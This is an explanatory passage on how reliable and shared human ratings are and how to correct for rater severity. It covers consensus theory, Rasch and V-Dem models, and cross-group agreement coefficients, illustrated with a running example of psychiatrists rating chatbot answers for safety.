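Average ratings of attractiveness can be highly reliable even when individual judges agree only moderately. Hönekopp ran three experiments in which judges rated photographs of faces from 1 to 7 and rated them all again a week later. In the first, with 77 faces and about 30 judges, the average ratings had a reliability of at least 0.95. Two judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.40, and a judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74.

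Differences between faces accounted for 34% of the variance and private taste for 33%. Severity accounted for 13%, shifts in a judge's general level from one week to the next for 2%, and other error for 18%. Private taste therefore made up 49% of the stable variance in judgements of particular faces. That share was 56% in the second experiment, where both the faces and the judges were Asian, Black and white, and 44% in the third, which had 100 judges.

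These figures exclude differences in severity, and Hönekopp isn't sure they should. Suppose one judge gives three faces 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The first may use the scale differently or may really find all three less attractive. In the third experiment, people who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look at the faces for longer (correlations of 0.23 to 0.31). Since people generally looked longer at attractive faces, some of the difference in severity probably reflected how attractive they found the faces. Counting all of the difference in severity as taste raises the private share to 57%, 65% and 57% in the three experiments.

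The same choice arises with safety, because a severe psychiatrist may have a stricter idea of what is safe or may just avoid high numbers. If the company counts the severity variance of 0.15 as part of each psychiatrist's standard, the shared part of their stable judgement falls from 0.57 to 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47.

Private taste strongly affects how judges rank individual faces. In the second experiment, at least one judge ranked the face with the best average first, but another ranked it 30th out of 60.

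The share also depends heavily on which items people rate. When Hönekopp analysed only the faces with middling average ratings, private taste rose to 84% of stable judgement. When he used only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. The variance due to private taste was nearly the same, at 0.64 and 0.68, but the variance between faces rose from 0.13 to 1.26. A narrow range of items lowers the shared part just as it lowers agreement coefficients. If the company chose answers with an item variance of 0.20 instead of 0.40, the shared part of its ratings would drop from 0.57 to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

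### Habits that carry over to new items

Some researchers look for stable differences without repeating any items. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared how people and language models think about emotions. Volunteers imagined being in short scenarios and feeling a named emotion, then answered 17 questions about each scenario, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it required. After exclusions, 41 people remained. Each had seen 30 of the 270 scenarios, and the average scenario had 3.7 raters. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.44, which by the Spearman-Brown formula means about 0.18 for a single rating.

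To test whether the disagreement was just noise, the researchers compared each person's 17 answers about a scenario with the average answers of the others who had rated it. They averaged these differences over a random half of the person's scenarios and correlated them with the differences in the other half. The correlation was 0.66. It dropped to near zero when they shuffled the people's identities, but stayed at 0.66 when they subtracted each person's overall average, so it didn't come from a general preference for high or low numbers.

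The researchers conclude that the differences between people are largely structured and not noise. People clearly did have lasting habits, but the correlation overstates how much these habits mattered in any single rating, because it compares averages over about 15 scenarios. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives a correlation of only about 0.11 between a person's departures in one scenario and their departures in another. The rest could be noise or lasting reactions to particular scenarios, and we can't tell which because nobody rated a scenario twice.

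These habits also differ from the private component in Hönekopp's experiments. Someone who reports more effort than other people in every scenario would produce the same result, and such a pattern is closer to severity on one question than to a personal view of particular scenarios. The company could use this method to detect that one of its psychiatrists always scores warmth generously, but it would still have to show that psychiatrist answer 37 again to learn whether they have a lasting opinion about it.

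### Comparing systems instead of answers

If the company mainly wants to know which version of its chatbot is safest, it needs the reliability of each version's average score. This can be much higher or lower than the reliability of scores for individual answers.

Suppose that each version answers its own random sample of prompts and the same three psychiatrists rate everything, so that severity affects all versions equally. The item variance of 0.40 now has two sources. Say that 0.05 comes from differences between versions and 0.35 from differences between answers by the same version. For the company's purpose only the 0.05 is signal. If each version supplies five answers, the reliability of its score is:

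0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35 / 5 + 0.45 / 15) = 0.33

This figure is far below the 0.73 for ranking individual answers with the same panel, but it rises to 0.83 with 50 answers per version, because a version's unusually good and bad answers average out.

More answers can't remove every kind of error. A psychiatrist may prefer one version to another, for instance because they like a chatty style. Suppose that 0.06 of the private variance of 0.30 comes from such preferences for whole versions. The reliability with 50 answers then falls to 0.63, and even an unlimited number of answers would raise it only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.06 / 3) = 0.71. Ten psychiatrists with 50 answers would reach 0.78. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, more items can make up for fewer raters only up to a point, so a company should first find out which source of error is largest.

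In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), people rated 300 responses from 25 language models for qualities such as caution and verbosity. Raters agreed modestly about individual responses, with ICCs of 0.18 to 0.43. The models' overall scores had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, despite a median of 37 ratings per model. If 37 people had all rated the same response, their average would have had a reliability of 0.89 even with a single-rating ICC of 0.18. But each model's ratings were spread across about 12 responses, so its score also depended on which responses people happened to see. The models may also have differed from each other less than individual responses did.

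The emotion study had the opposite pattern. The average rating of a scenario had a reliability of only 0.44, but when the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' average profiles for whole emotions correlated at 0.91. Each profile covered at least 14 scenarios, and emotions such as anger and hope differ greatly.

### Testing for a single answer key

Generalizability theory estimates how much raters share on average, but an average of 0.57 might come from two groups that each agree closely among themselves but differ from each other. *Cultural consensus theory* tests more directly whether a single set of right answers underlies everyone's ratings. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists, who often don't know the right answers to their questions about a culture or which informants know them.

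The theory makes three assumptions. First, one answer key applies to everybody. Second, raters answer independently, so they agree only because they know the key or guess alike. Third, a rater's chance of knowing the answer, which Romney and colleagues call the rater's *competence*, is the same for every question. This requires questions of equal difficulty, but their simulations suggested that even fairly large differences in difficulty do little harm.

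If two raters with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 mark answers as safe or unsafe, both know the right mark for 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the answers. On the other 52%, at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. They should therefore match on 48% + 26% = 74% of the answers. Conversely, doubling the proportion of matches and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two competences (2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48).

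Suppose psychiatrists A and B match on 74% of the answers, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%. The products of their competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. A's competence is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, which makes B's 0.6 and C's 0.5. The company has graded its psychiatrists without an answer key, and it can estimate the key by giving more weight to the votes of the more competent ones.

But three psychiatrists are too few to show whether a single key exists. They provide three equations for three unknown competences, so almost any pattern of agreement will fit. Ten psychiatrists provide 45 equations for ten unknowns, which will fit only if the assumptions are roughly true.

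Researchers use *factor analysis* to check whether a single answer key fits the ratings. A factor is a list with one number for each rater, chosen so that the product of any two raters' numbers is as close as possible to their agreement. Its *eigenvalue* measures how much of the overall agreement it accounts for. If the raters share a single answer key, the first factor contains their competences and nothing systematic remains for a second. Romney and colleagues therefore require that all the numbers in the first factor are positive, that its eigenvalue is several times as large as the second, and that the remaining eigenvalues are small and decline slowly.

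They tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The estimated answer key was wrong on only one question, about the star of *Spartacus*, who most students wrongly thought was Burton.

The theory can be tested because some data do not fit it. In Guatemala, Weller had asked townspeople which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed cold remedies. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variance in answers about contagion and the second for 8%. For remedies, they accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first factor. The researchers then analysed only the 12 informants with positive scores, in case they formed a culture of their own, but their answers did not fit the theory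 either. The townspeople shared beliefs about contagion but had no coherent set of beliefs about remedies.

When raters do share an answer key, a small panel can be enough to find it. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. If average competence is 0.5, 23 are needed.

Many researchers require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second, but this is only a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) applies a version of the theory to eight sets of judgements, on topics including state capitals, art and skin lesions. The ratio was below 3 in four of them, but the model still performed well. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes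 replacing the ratio with a check of how well a single answer key predicts what the informants said.

### How two camps can pass the test

A ratio above 3 can be misleading as well. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extend the theory to numerical ratings and to raters who follow different answer keys. They prove that:

correlation between two raters = first rater's correlation with their own key × second rater's correlation with their own key × correlation between the two keys

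Imagine ten psychiatrists, five from each of two schools, whose ratings all correlate at 0.8 with their own school's key. Two members of the same school then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two keys correlate at 0.6, members of different schools correlate at 0.38. The correlation matrix's first two eigenvalues are 5.48 and 1.64, a ratio of 3.3, and all ten raters have positive loadings on the first factor. The panel therefore passes the test for a single shared key, although the two schools' keys share only 0.6² = 36% of their variance.

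The other eight eigenvalues are more informative, because each is only 0.36. Anders and colleagues recommend plotting all the eigenvalues in order and counting those before the sharp drop, which gives two here. This method works less well when the keys are more alike. If they correlated at 0.9, the second eigenvalue would be 0.68, and chance variation in a small study could easily hide the difference between 0.68 and 0.36.

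The analysis can miss a small camp in another way. Suppose eight of the ten psychiatrists follow one key and two follow an unrelated one. The ten eigenvalues are the same as before, so the ratio is again 3.3. The two dissenters get a competence of zero on the first factor. The company would conclude that it had eight experts and two people who were guessing, when the two might be following a careful standard of their own.

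The dissenters would also lose their influence on the result. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which uses the theory to compare language models with survey respondents, estimates the consensus as an average weighted by competence. With similar weights, the company's safety scores would reflect the ratings of the eight psychiatrists but not those of the other two.

Models with several answer keys can avoid this. The one by Anders and colleagues assigns each rater to a camp and estimates a key for each camp, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on it. But these models need far more raters than most expert panels have. Anders and colleagues illustrated theirs with simulated camps of 15 raters each.

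With a small panel, repeated ratings can help show whether somebody with low competence is guessing. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which James Boster led members of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people, through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. Those who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he tested them again. A single answer key would produce this pattern, because people who don't know a plant often guess differently the next time. If the company's two dissenters repeat their own ratings as reliably as the other eight psychiatrists do, they are probably not guessing. If they also agree with each other, they may belong to a second school of thought.

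## Can a statistical model correct for harsh or erratic raters?

Averaging dilutes the effect of a harsh psychiatrist, but the company has to pay for many ratings of every answer. It may be cheaper to estimate how harsh each psychiatrist is and adjust the scores.

Psychometricians call severity and other habits that distort ratings *rater effects*. *Centrality* pulls a rater's scores towards the middle of the scale, as when a psychiatrist gives almost everything a 3, and *extremity* pushes them towards the ends. A rater with a *restricted range* uses only part of the scale, perhaps only 4 and 5. An *erratic* rater's scores depend only weakly on the items. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) also lists *halo*, where one strong impression, such as an answer's warmth, affects the scores on every criterion.

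### Subtracting severity

Suppose answer X averages 3.0 and answer Y averages 3.3, so Y looks safer. But the psychiatrists who rated X usually score 0.5 below the panel average, and those who rated Y usually score 0.4 above it. The adjusted scores are 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 for X and 3.3 − 0.4 = 2.9 for Y, so X now looks safer.

The company can't get the 0.5 and the 0.4 from each psychiatrist's average alone, because a psychiatrist with a low average may be harsh or may have received worse answers. It needs psychiatrists to rate some of the same answers, though two psychiatrists can also be compared through a third. If A scores 0.3 lower than B on the answers they share, and B scores 0.4 lower than C on others, then A is about 0.7 more severe than C. But if A and B rate only the first 50 answers while C and D rate only the last 50, the company can't tell whether one pair is harsher or received worse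 answers.

Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, suggests connecting raters by rotating the pairs who work together or having everyone rate a few common items. Assigning items at random also works, because raters then get equally good items on average.

A few shared answers are not enough to estimate how much two raters differ in severity. In the company's earlier example, the difference between two psychiatrists' ratings of the same answer has a variance of 0.90 after allowing for severity. If they share ten answers, the standard error of their estimated difference in severity is √(0.90/10) = 0.30, so the estimate could easily be wrong by 0.6. Individual severities in that example have a standard deviation of 0.39, so the adjustment might make the ratings less accurate. With 40 shared answers, the margin of error falls to about 0.3.

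A rater's severity also has to be constant across items. Suppose a psychiatrist scores answers about medication a full point too low but rates all other answers as the rest of the panel does. If half of the answers they score are about medication, their estimated severity is 0.5 points. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the medication answers half a point too low and makes the others half a point too high.

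Like averaging, even a perfect adjustment can't remove leniency that the whole panel shares.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding and subtracting points works badly near the ends of the scale, where a lenient psychiatrist who has already given a 5 can't go any higher. The *many-facet Rasch model* avoids this by applying the adjustment to the odds of each score. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who estimated people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. For each step up the scale, from score *k* − 1 to score *k*:

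log(probability of *k* / probability of *k* − 1) = item quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold *k*

- *Item quality* is how much of the construct the item has, such as how safe an answer is.
- *Criterion difficulty* is how hard it is to score well on a particular criterion. Few answers may do well on being clear about the chatbot's limits, for instance.
- *Rater severity* is how reluctant the rater is to give high scores.
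- *Threshold k* is how hard it is to get from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Each step has its own threshold, so the steps need not be equal.

The model places answer quality, criterion difficulty, rater severity and the threshold between adjacent ratings on one log-odds scale, in units called *logits*. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the criterion a difficulty of 0.2, the psychiatrist a severity of 0.3, and the step from 3 to 4 a threshold of 0.5. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, so the two ratings are equally likely. For a colleague with a severity of −0.7, the log-odds are 1.0, which makes a 4 about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings together.

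In *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) applied the model to an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges marked 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 to 3. Only one judge marked each piece of work, but three judges shared each candidate's tasks, and the organisers rotated the judges so that the severity of all 15 could be compared. Severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, a far wider range than chance would produce. The most lenient judge's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 2.4 times those of the most severe judge.

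One candidate scored 25 out of 45, mostly from severe judges, and another scored 33, mostly from lenient ones. With a pass mark of 30, the first would have failed and the second passed. Adjusting for the judges' severity, the model estimated their abilities at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. The standard error of the first candidate's estimate was 0.27, so the analysis shows that the two were about equally good, but not that the first was better.

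### Ranking AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 ways of summarising news articles. These included AI models, human writers and copying an article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings. Among summaries rated by at least two people, agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

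Three raters tended to be severe, three tended to be lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. In the plain averages, T5 ranked first among the AI models. After the adjustment for rater differences, two models trained on human preferences overtook T5 and also beat the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

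The design of the study makes this explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The researchers also had to fit a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a single model for all 19. Scores from separate models are comparable only if the models share a fixed reference point, such as raters whose severity stays the same, but the raters' estimated severity varied from system to system. The new ranking may therefore partly result from how the researchers fitted the models. They call their results a proof of concept, which seems right.

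### People and language models on one scale

A Rasch model can also show how AI raters differ from human ones. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) started from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The researchers asked nine language models the same questions about 70 of the comments, each rated by more than 200 people. They then estimated how severe each language model was, keeping the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed at the values estimated from human ratings.

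High scores mean "hateful" here, so a severe rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful. All nine language models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. Severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options were about three times those of GPT-5.4. Across a larger set of 33 language models, more capable models tended to be more severe, and so closer to people (a correlation of 0.52).

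A single severity figure doesn't fully describe these models, however. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model was equally severe on every question, and 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from what constant severity would predict. The models were especially likely to rate a comment as hate speech but less likely to rate it as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models rated one comment about disabled people as a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it as a call for genocide. Subtracting a constant would make the models' answers to some questions less like people's. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, and reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe.

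### Experts who each know one country

Linking raters is hardest when few of them can rate the same items. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts to rate countries on matters such as freedom from political killings, which is scored from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). V-Dem has recruited more than 5,000 experts and aims for at least five per country and year, but most rate only one country.

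Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error and then turns that perception into a score using personal thresholds. Suppose two experts both perceive a level of 0.8. If one moves from a 2 ("somewhat respected") to a 3 ("mostly respected") at 0.5 and the other at 1.0, the first gives a 3 and the second a 2. Each threshold can differ between experts, so the model allows one expert to be harsher than another at one point on the scale and more lenient at another point. It also estimates how large each expert's errors usually are and gives more weight to experts with smaller errors.

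V-Dem links its experts in several ways. About 12% of them are *bridge coders*, who rate at least one other country over a long period. Another 350 rated several countries for a single date, usually in 2012. Since 2015, experts have also rated *vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary countries that require no local knowledge. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so a consistent difference between two experts' ratings probably reflects their thresholds. The company could likewise write a few answers that fall near the border between two scores and have every psychiatrist rate them.

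Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that these links are still too sparse to make countries fully comparable. An earlier version of the model started by assuming that every country was average, which pulled the estimate for the Netherlands towards the middle of the scale. The estimate even fell for 2013–2014, the only period when all the experts agreed that the country had no political killings. The current version starts from the experts' average rating and moves away from it only where the data justify this. Where there are few links, the corrected score is therefore close to the ordinary average.

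Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested models of this kind on simulated ratings whose true values they had set. The models beat plain averages when experts differed in their thresholds and reliability, and did about as well when they didn't. This is good evidence that the correction works when experts differ in the ways it allows for. But every simulated country had one true value in each year, so the test didn't cover experts who disagree over what is being measured.

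For labels without an order, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a similar correction in 1979. Their method estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, uses them to estimate the raters' error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Suppose half of all answers are unsafe, and three psychiatrists make their errors independently. One labels 90% of safe answers and 90% of unsafe answers correctly, and the other two label 60% of each correctly. If the first says "unsafe" and the other two say "safe", the odds that the answer is unsafe are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the method would label it unsafe despite the majority.

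### Assuming one construct in order to measure it

All of these models assume that the raters are judging the same quality. When two psychiatrists rate the safety of an answer as 2 and 4, the model can attribute the gap to severity, thresholds or error, but not to different ideas of safety. So a company can't use the adjusted scores as evidence that its psychiatrists share a construct.

V-Dem's data show how such a correction can go wrong. One expert rated Russia freest from political killings during Stalin's rule, and the models that estimate reliability gave this expert little weight, which seems right. Another expert said political killings happened occasionally in Canada until the 1960s, while all the others said there were none. This expert may have been careless or may have counted deaths that the others left out. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that their approach assumes the average expert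 is unbiased once the model accounts for differences in thresholds, and that it can treat systematic disagreement as random error.

Adjusting for severity can remove knowledge as well as bias. V-Dem finds that experts rate their own countries more harshly than outsiders do. Correcting for this makes the scores fairer if the experts have stricter standards, but worse if they know about abuses that outsiders have missed.

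When a model fits the ratings poorly, researchers in the Rasch tradition treat this as a sign that something is wrong with the items, the raters or the construct, rather than adding terms until the model fits. This is a partial answer, and how much it helps depends on whether their checks can detect the problem.

### What fit statistics reveal

The usual check on a rater is the *infit statistic*. For each rating, the model gives an expected score and a variance, which is how much the score should vary by chance. The *residual* is the actual score minus the expected one, and:

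infit = sum of squared residuals / sum of expected variances

An infit near 1 means the rater is about as unpredictable as the model expects. Suppose the expected scores for four answers are 3.2, 2.5, 4.1 and 3.6, each with a variance of 0.6. A psychiatrist who gives 3, 3, 4 and 4 has an infit of 0.46 / 2.4 = 0.19, which is suspiciously predictable. One who gives 5, 1, 3 and 5 has an infit of 8.66 / 2.4 = 3.6, which suggests erratic rating or a different standard. Real analyses need far more than four ratings.

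Infit works well for finding erratic raters but less well for finding those who overuse the middle of the scale. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for the Facets software that fits these models, the latter usually have infit values noticeably below 1. But Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, found infit inconsistent for detecting them in simulations and unsuitable in data from a speaking exam. If ten criteria differ widely in difficulty, a rater who gives a 3 on all of them will be far from many expected scores, which pushes infit above 1.

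Correlating a rater's residuals with the expected scores works better. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale scores good items too low and poor items too high, so the correlation is negative. Standard many-facet models don't correct for this habit, but an extended version does. Jin and Eckes describe an earlier study in which that correction moved candidates by an average of about five places in a writing test and three in a speaking test.

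The thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale. It should take a more hateful comment to move a rater from "neither" to "agree" than from "disagree" to "neither". In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the language models' thresholds for the question about violence were out of order, so the five options didn't mark five increasing levels. Yet the models agreed well on that question, with an alpha of 0.76. The usual remedy for out-of-order thresholds is to merge some of the options.

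Companies should be careful when acting on such statistics. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for possible retraining. This is a practical way to decide whom to look at first, but it flags the same share of raters however good the panel is. V-Dem also screens for unusual patterns, then looks for historical events that might explain them. It has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen experts.

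### What fit statistics miss

If psychiatrists all score answers by whether an answer includes a helpline, they will appear to be excellent raters, because fit statistics compare raters' scores with the predictions of a model fitted to those same raters' scores.

Pressure to agree can also go unnoticed. Some exam boards call in a third judge when two judges differ by more than one point, and may drop judges who disagree too often. Linacre argues that judges respond by avoiding extreme scores. The unusually small disagreements then lead to model thresholds that are far apart, which falsely makes the ranking look highly reliable. *Diagnosing Misfit* (Wright, 1991) lists collusion as a possible explanation when judges are too predictable and seem unanimous. This pattern is easier to spot when only some of the judges have conferred, because their scores can be compared with those of judges who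 disagree normally.

Fit statistics can miss even a panel whose two halves rank the answers in opposite order. Suppose psychiatrists from one school rate five answers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, while an equal number from another school rate them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every answer averages 3, and so does every psychiatrist. In the fitted model, the answers are therefore equally safe, the psychiatrists are equally severe, and all five scores are equally likely for any answer, which gives each score a variance of 2. Each psychiatrist's squared residuals are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so everyone's infit is 10 / (5 × 2) = 1, the value that indicates perfect fit.

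The split is obvious when the company compares the psychiatrists' residuals, which correlate at 1 within each school and −1 between schools. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked whether their four criteria measured roughly one thing, but that check can't show whether the 15 raters shared a standard. To compare raters' residuals, the company needs several psychiatrists to rate many of the same answers. Rasch models are attractive partly because they can work with little overlap, but less overlap makes it harder to check whether the raters were judging the same thing.

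## Do raters from different groups judge alike?

A company can look for a split panel more directly if it knows which raters share a profession, a hospital, a school of therapy or a demographic trait such as age or race. Suppose it hires five psychiatrists from each of two hospitals, and all ten rate the same 100 answers.

The hospitals could differ in average severity, in how they rank the answers, or in how closely their own psychiatrists agree. As with individual raters, a difference in severity affects which answers pass but not how they rank. If the hospitals rank the answers differently, their psychiatrists may mean different things by "safety". If one hospital's psychiatrists agree no better with each other than with outsiders, that hospital probably has no standard of its own.

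### Agreement within groups and between them

The company can compare how well psychiatrists agree in pairs from the same hospital and in pairs from different hospitals. If both kinds of pair agree equally well, a psychiatrist's hospital doesn't predict whom they will agree with, even if agreement is low in both.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend Cohen's kappa to pairs from different groups:

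cross-kappa = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, one from each group. De is the average disagreement across all pairs of ratings with one from each group, regardless of item.

Cross-kappa will be low if the groups have different standards, but also if the raters in each group can't agree among themselves. Wong and Paritosh's team therefore divide it by the agreement within the groups:

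normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within group A × agreement within group B)

Suppose agreement is 0.50 within the first hospital, 0.32 within the second and 0.20 between them. The square root of 0.50 × 0.32 is 0.40, which is roughly the highest cross-kappa possible given the disagreement within each hospital. The normalised value is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. It estimates how well the hospitals' average ratings would correlate if each hospital had a very large number of psychiatrists. The formula is Spearman's correction with agreement within a group in place of each rater's stability, so it corrects for raters' private standards as well as noise.

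Differences in severity lower both cross-kappa and its normalised value. Suppose any two psychiatrists' ratings correlate at 0.50, whichever hospital they come from, but one hospital's ratings are one standard deviation lower. Cross-kappa is then 0.33 and the normalised value 0.67, even though the hospitals' averages over many psychiatrists would order the answers identically. The company should first compare the hospitals' average scores, then subtract each hospital's average from its ratings before checking whether the hospitals order the answers differently.

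Wong and colleagues tried the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in short videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur marked which of 30 emotions they saw.

| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
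| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other about contentment more than raters in the other two cities did, but they agreed with raters in Mexico City no more than would be expected by chance. They seem to have shared an idea of what contentment looks like that differed from the one used in Mexico City.

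The figure for awe is much less certain. Agreement within the cities is so low that a cross-kappa of 0.04 instead of 0.08 would have halved the normalised value to 0.34. Wong and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty with a bootstrap, but say researchers still need to study how these coefficients behave in large samples.

Low agreement often has nothing to do with groups. In the news-video tasks that Inel and colleagues repeated, raters from different rounds agreed about as well as raters from the same round, so the low agreement came from the task itself. For the facial expressions, however, Inel and colleagues found overall agreement of only 0.13 in a further round with an international pool, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities. Mixing groups with different standards would produce such a drop, but the international raters may also have been less careful.

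A company can use the same comparison to check whether cheaper raters could replace its psychiatrists. Wong and colleagues recommend having trusted experts rate a random subset of the items. The cheaper raters are a good substitute if their internal agreement is similar to the experts' and the normalised cross-kappa is close to 1. If the cheaper raters agree with each other much more than the experts do, they may have colluded or followed an oversimplified rubric, such as looking only for a helpline.

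### Could the grouping be an accident?

Any way of dividing ten psychiatrists into two groups will produce some difference between them. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. They start with a *group association index*:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The index is 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 for the first hospital and 0.32 / 0.20 = 1.6 for the second. A value of 1 means that the group's members agree with outsiders as well as they agree with each other. A value below 1 means that they agree better with outsiders than with each other.

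The next step is a *permutation test*. A computer repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the raters, keeping each rater's ratings together, and recalculates the index each time. If few of the shuffles give a value as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. Each rater's ratings must stay together because one person's 100 ratings reflect the same habits, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence about a hospital.

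The test of agreement between hospitals has little power with a tiny panel. Three psychiatrists from each of two hospitals can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.10. With five from each hospital, there are 126 ways to split them into two equal groups.

### A thousand conversations and a hundred raters

Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more in *DICES Dataset*. The conversations had up to five turns and came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the data, DICES-350, 123 Americans from different age and racial groups each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation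 the same label, which left 104. A second part, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from 173 people in the United States and India who each rated a subset.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their index to DICES-350, counting a conversation as unsafe for a rater who flagged it on any criterion. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. These groups did differ from chance before any correction for the number of tests:

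| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Agreement was unusually high among White men and unusually low among White women, so an analysis by race alone would have missed both patterns. Asian women agreed less with each other than with other people, which is the opposite of what a shared perspective would produce.

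Some of these results are probably due to chance. The researchers ran 60 tests, three for each of 20 groups. Their p-values count only shuffled results in the same direction as the real one, so about 10% of purely random results, or six in 60, would pass at the 5% level. Seventeen passed, which suggests that some differences are real but doesn't show which ones. After a correction for multiple tests, only the index for White men and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else remained significant.

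Which group agrees most also depends on the coefficient. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed most by Krippendorff's alpha, but White raters agreed most by the share of people who chose the most popular label, which isn't corrected for chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high agreement among White men to their choosing "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the data overall. But alpha already corrects for how common each label is, so this preference alone doesn't explain their result.

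### What the multilevel models added

The group association index measures agreement, so it doesn't directly show which groups call more conversations unsafe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, using both parts of DICES, which together cover 252 raters and 1,340 conversations.

The analysis used *multilevel models*, which estimate the effects of groups while allowing for differences between individual raters and between conversations. The models can also include combinations, such as an effect of being an Asian woman beyond the separate effects of being Asian and being a woman. They pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average unless the data clearly support a difference, which gives some protection against flukes.

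The combination of race and gender had strong effects, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every race responded to how harmful experts had judged a conversation to be, but South Asian and Indigenous raters responded more strongly. Education also had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters. However, there were only ten of them, so a different group might give quite different results.

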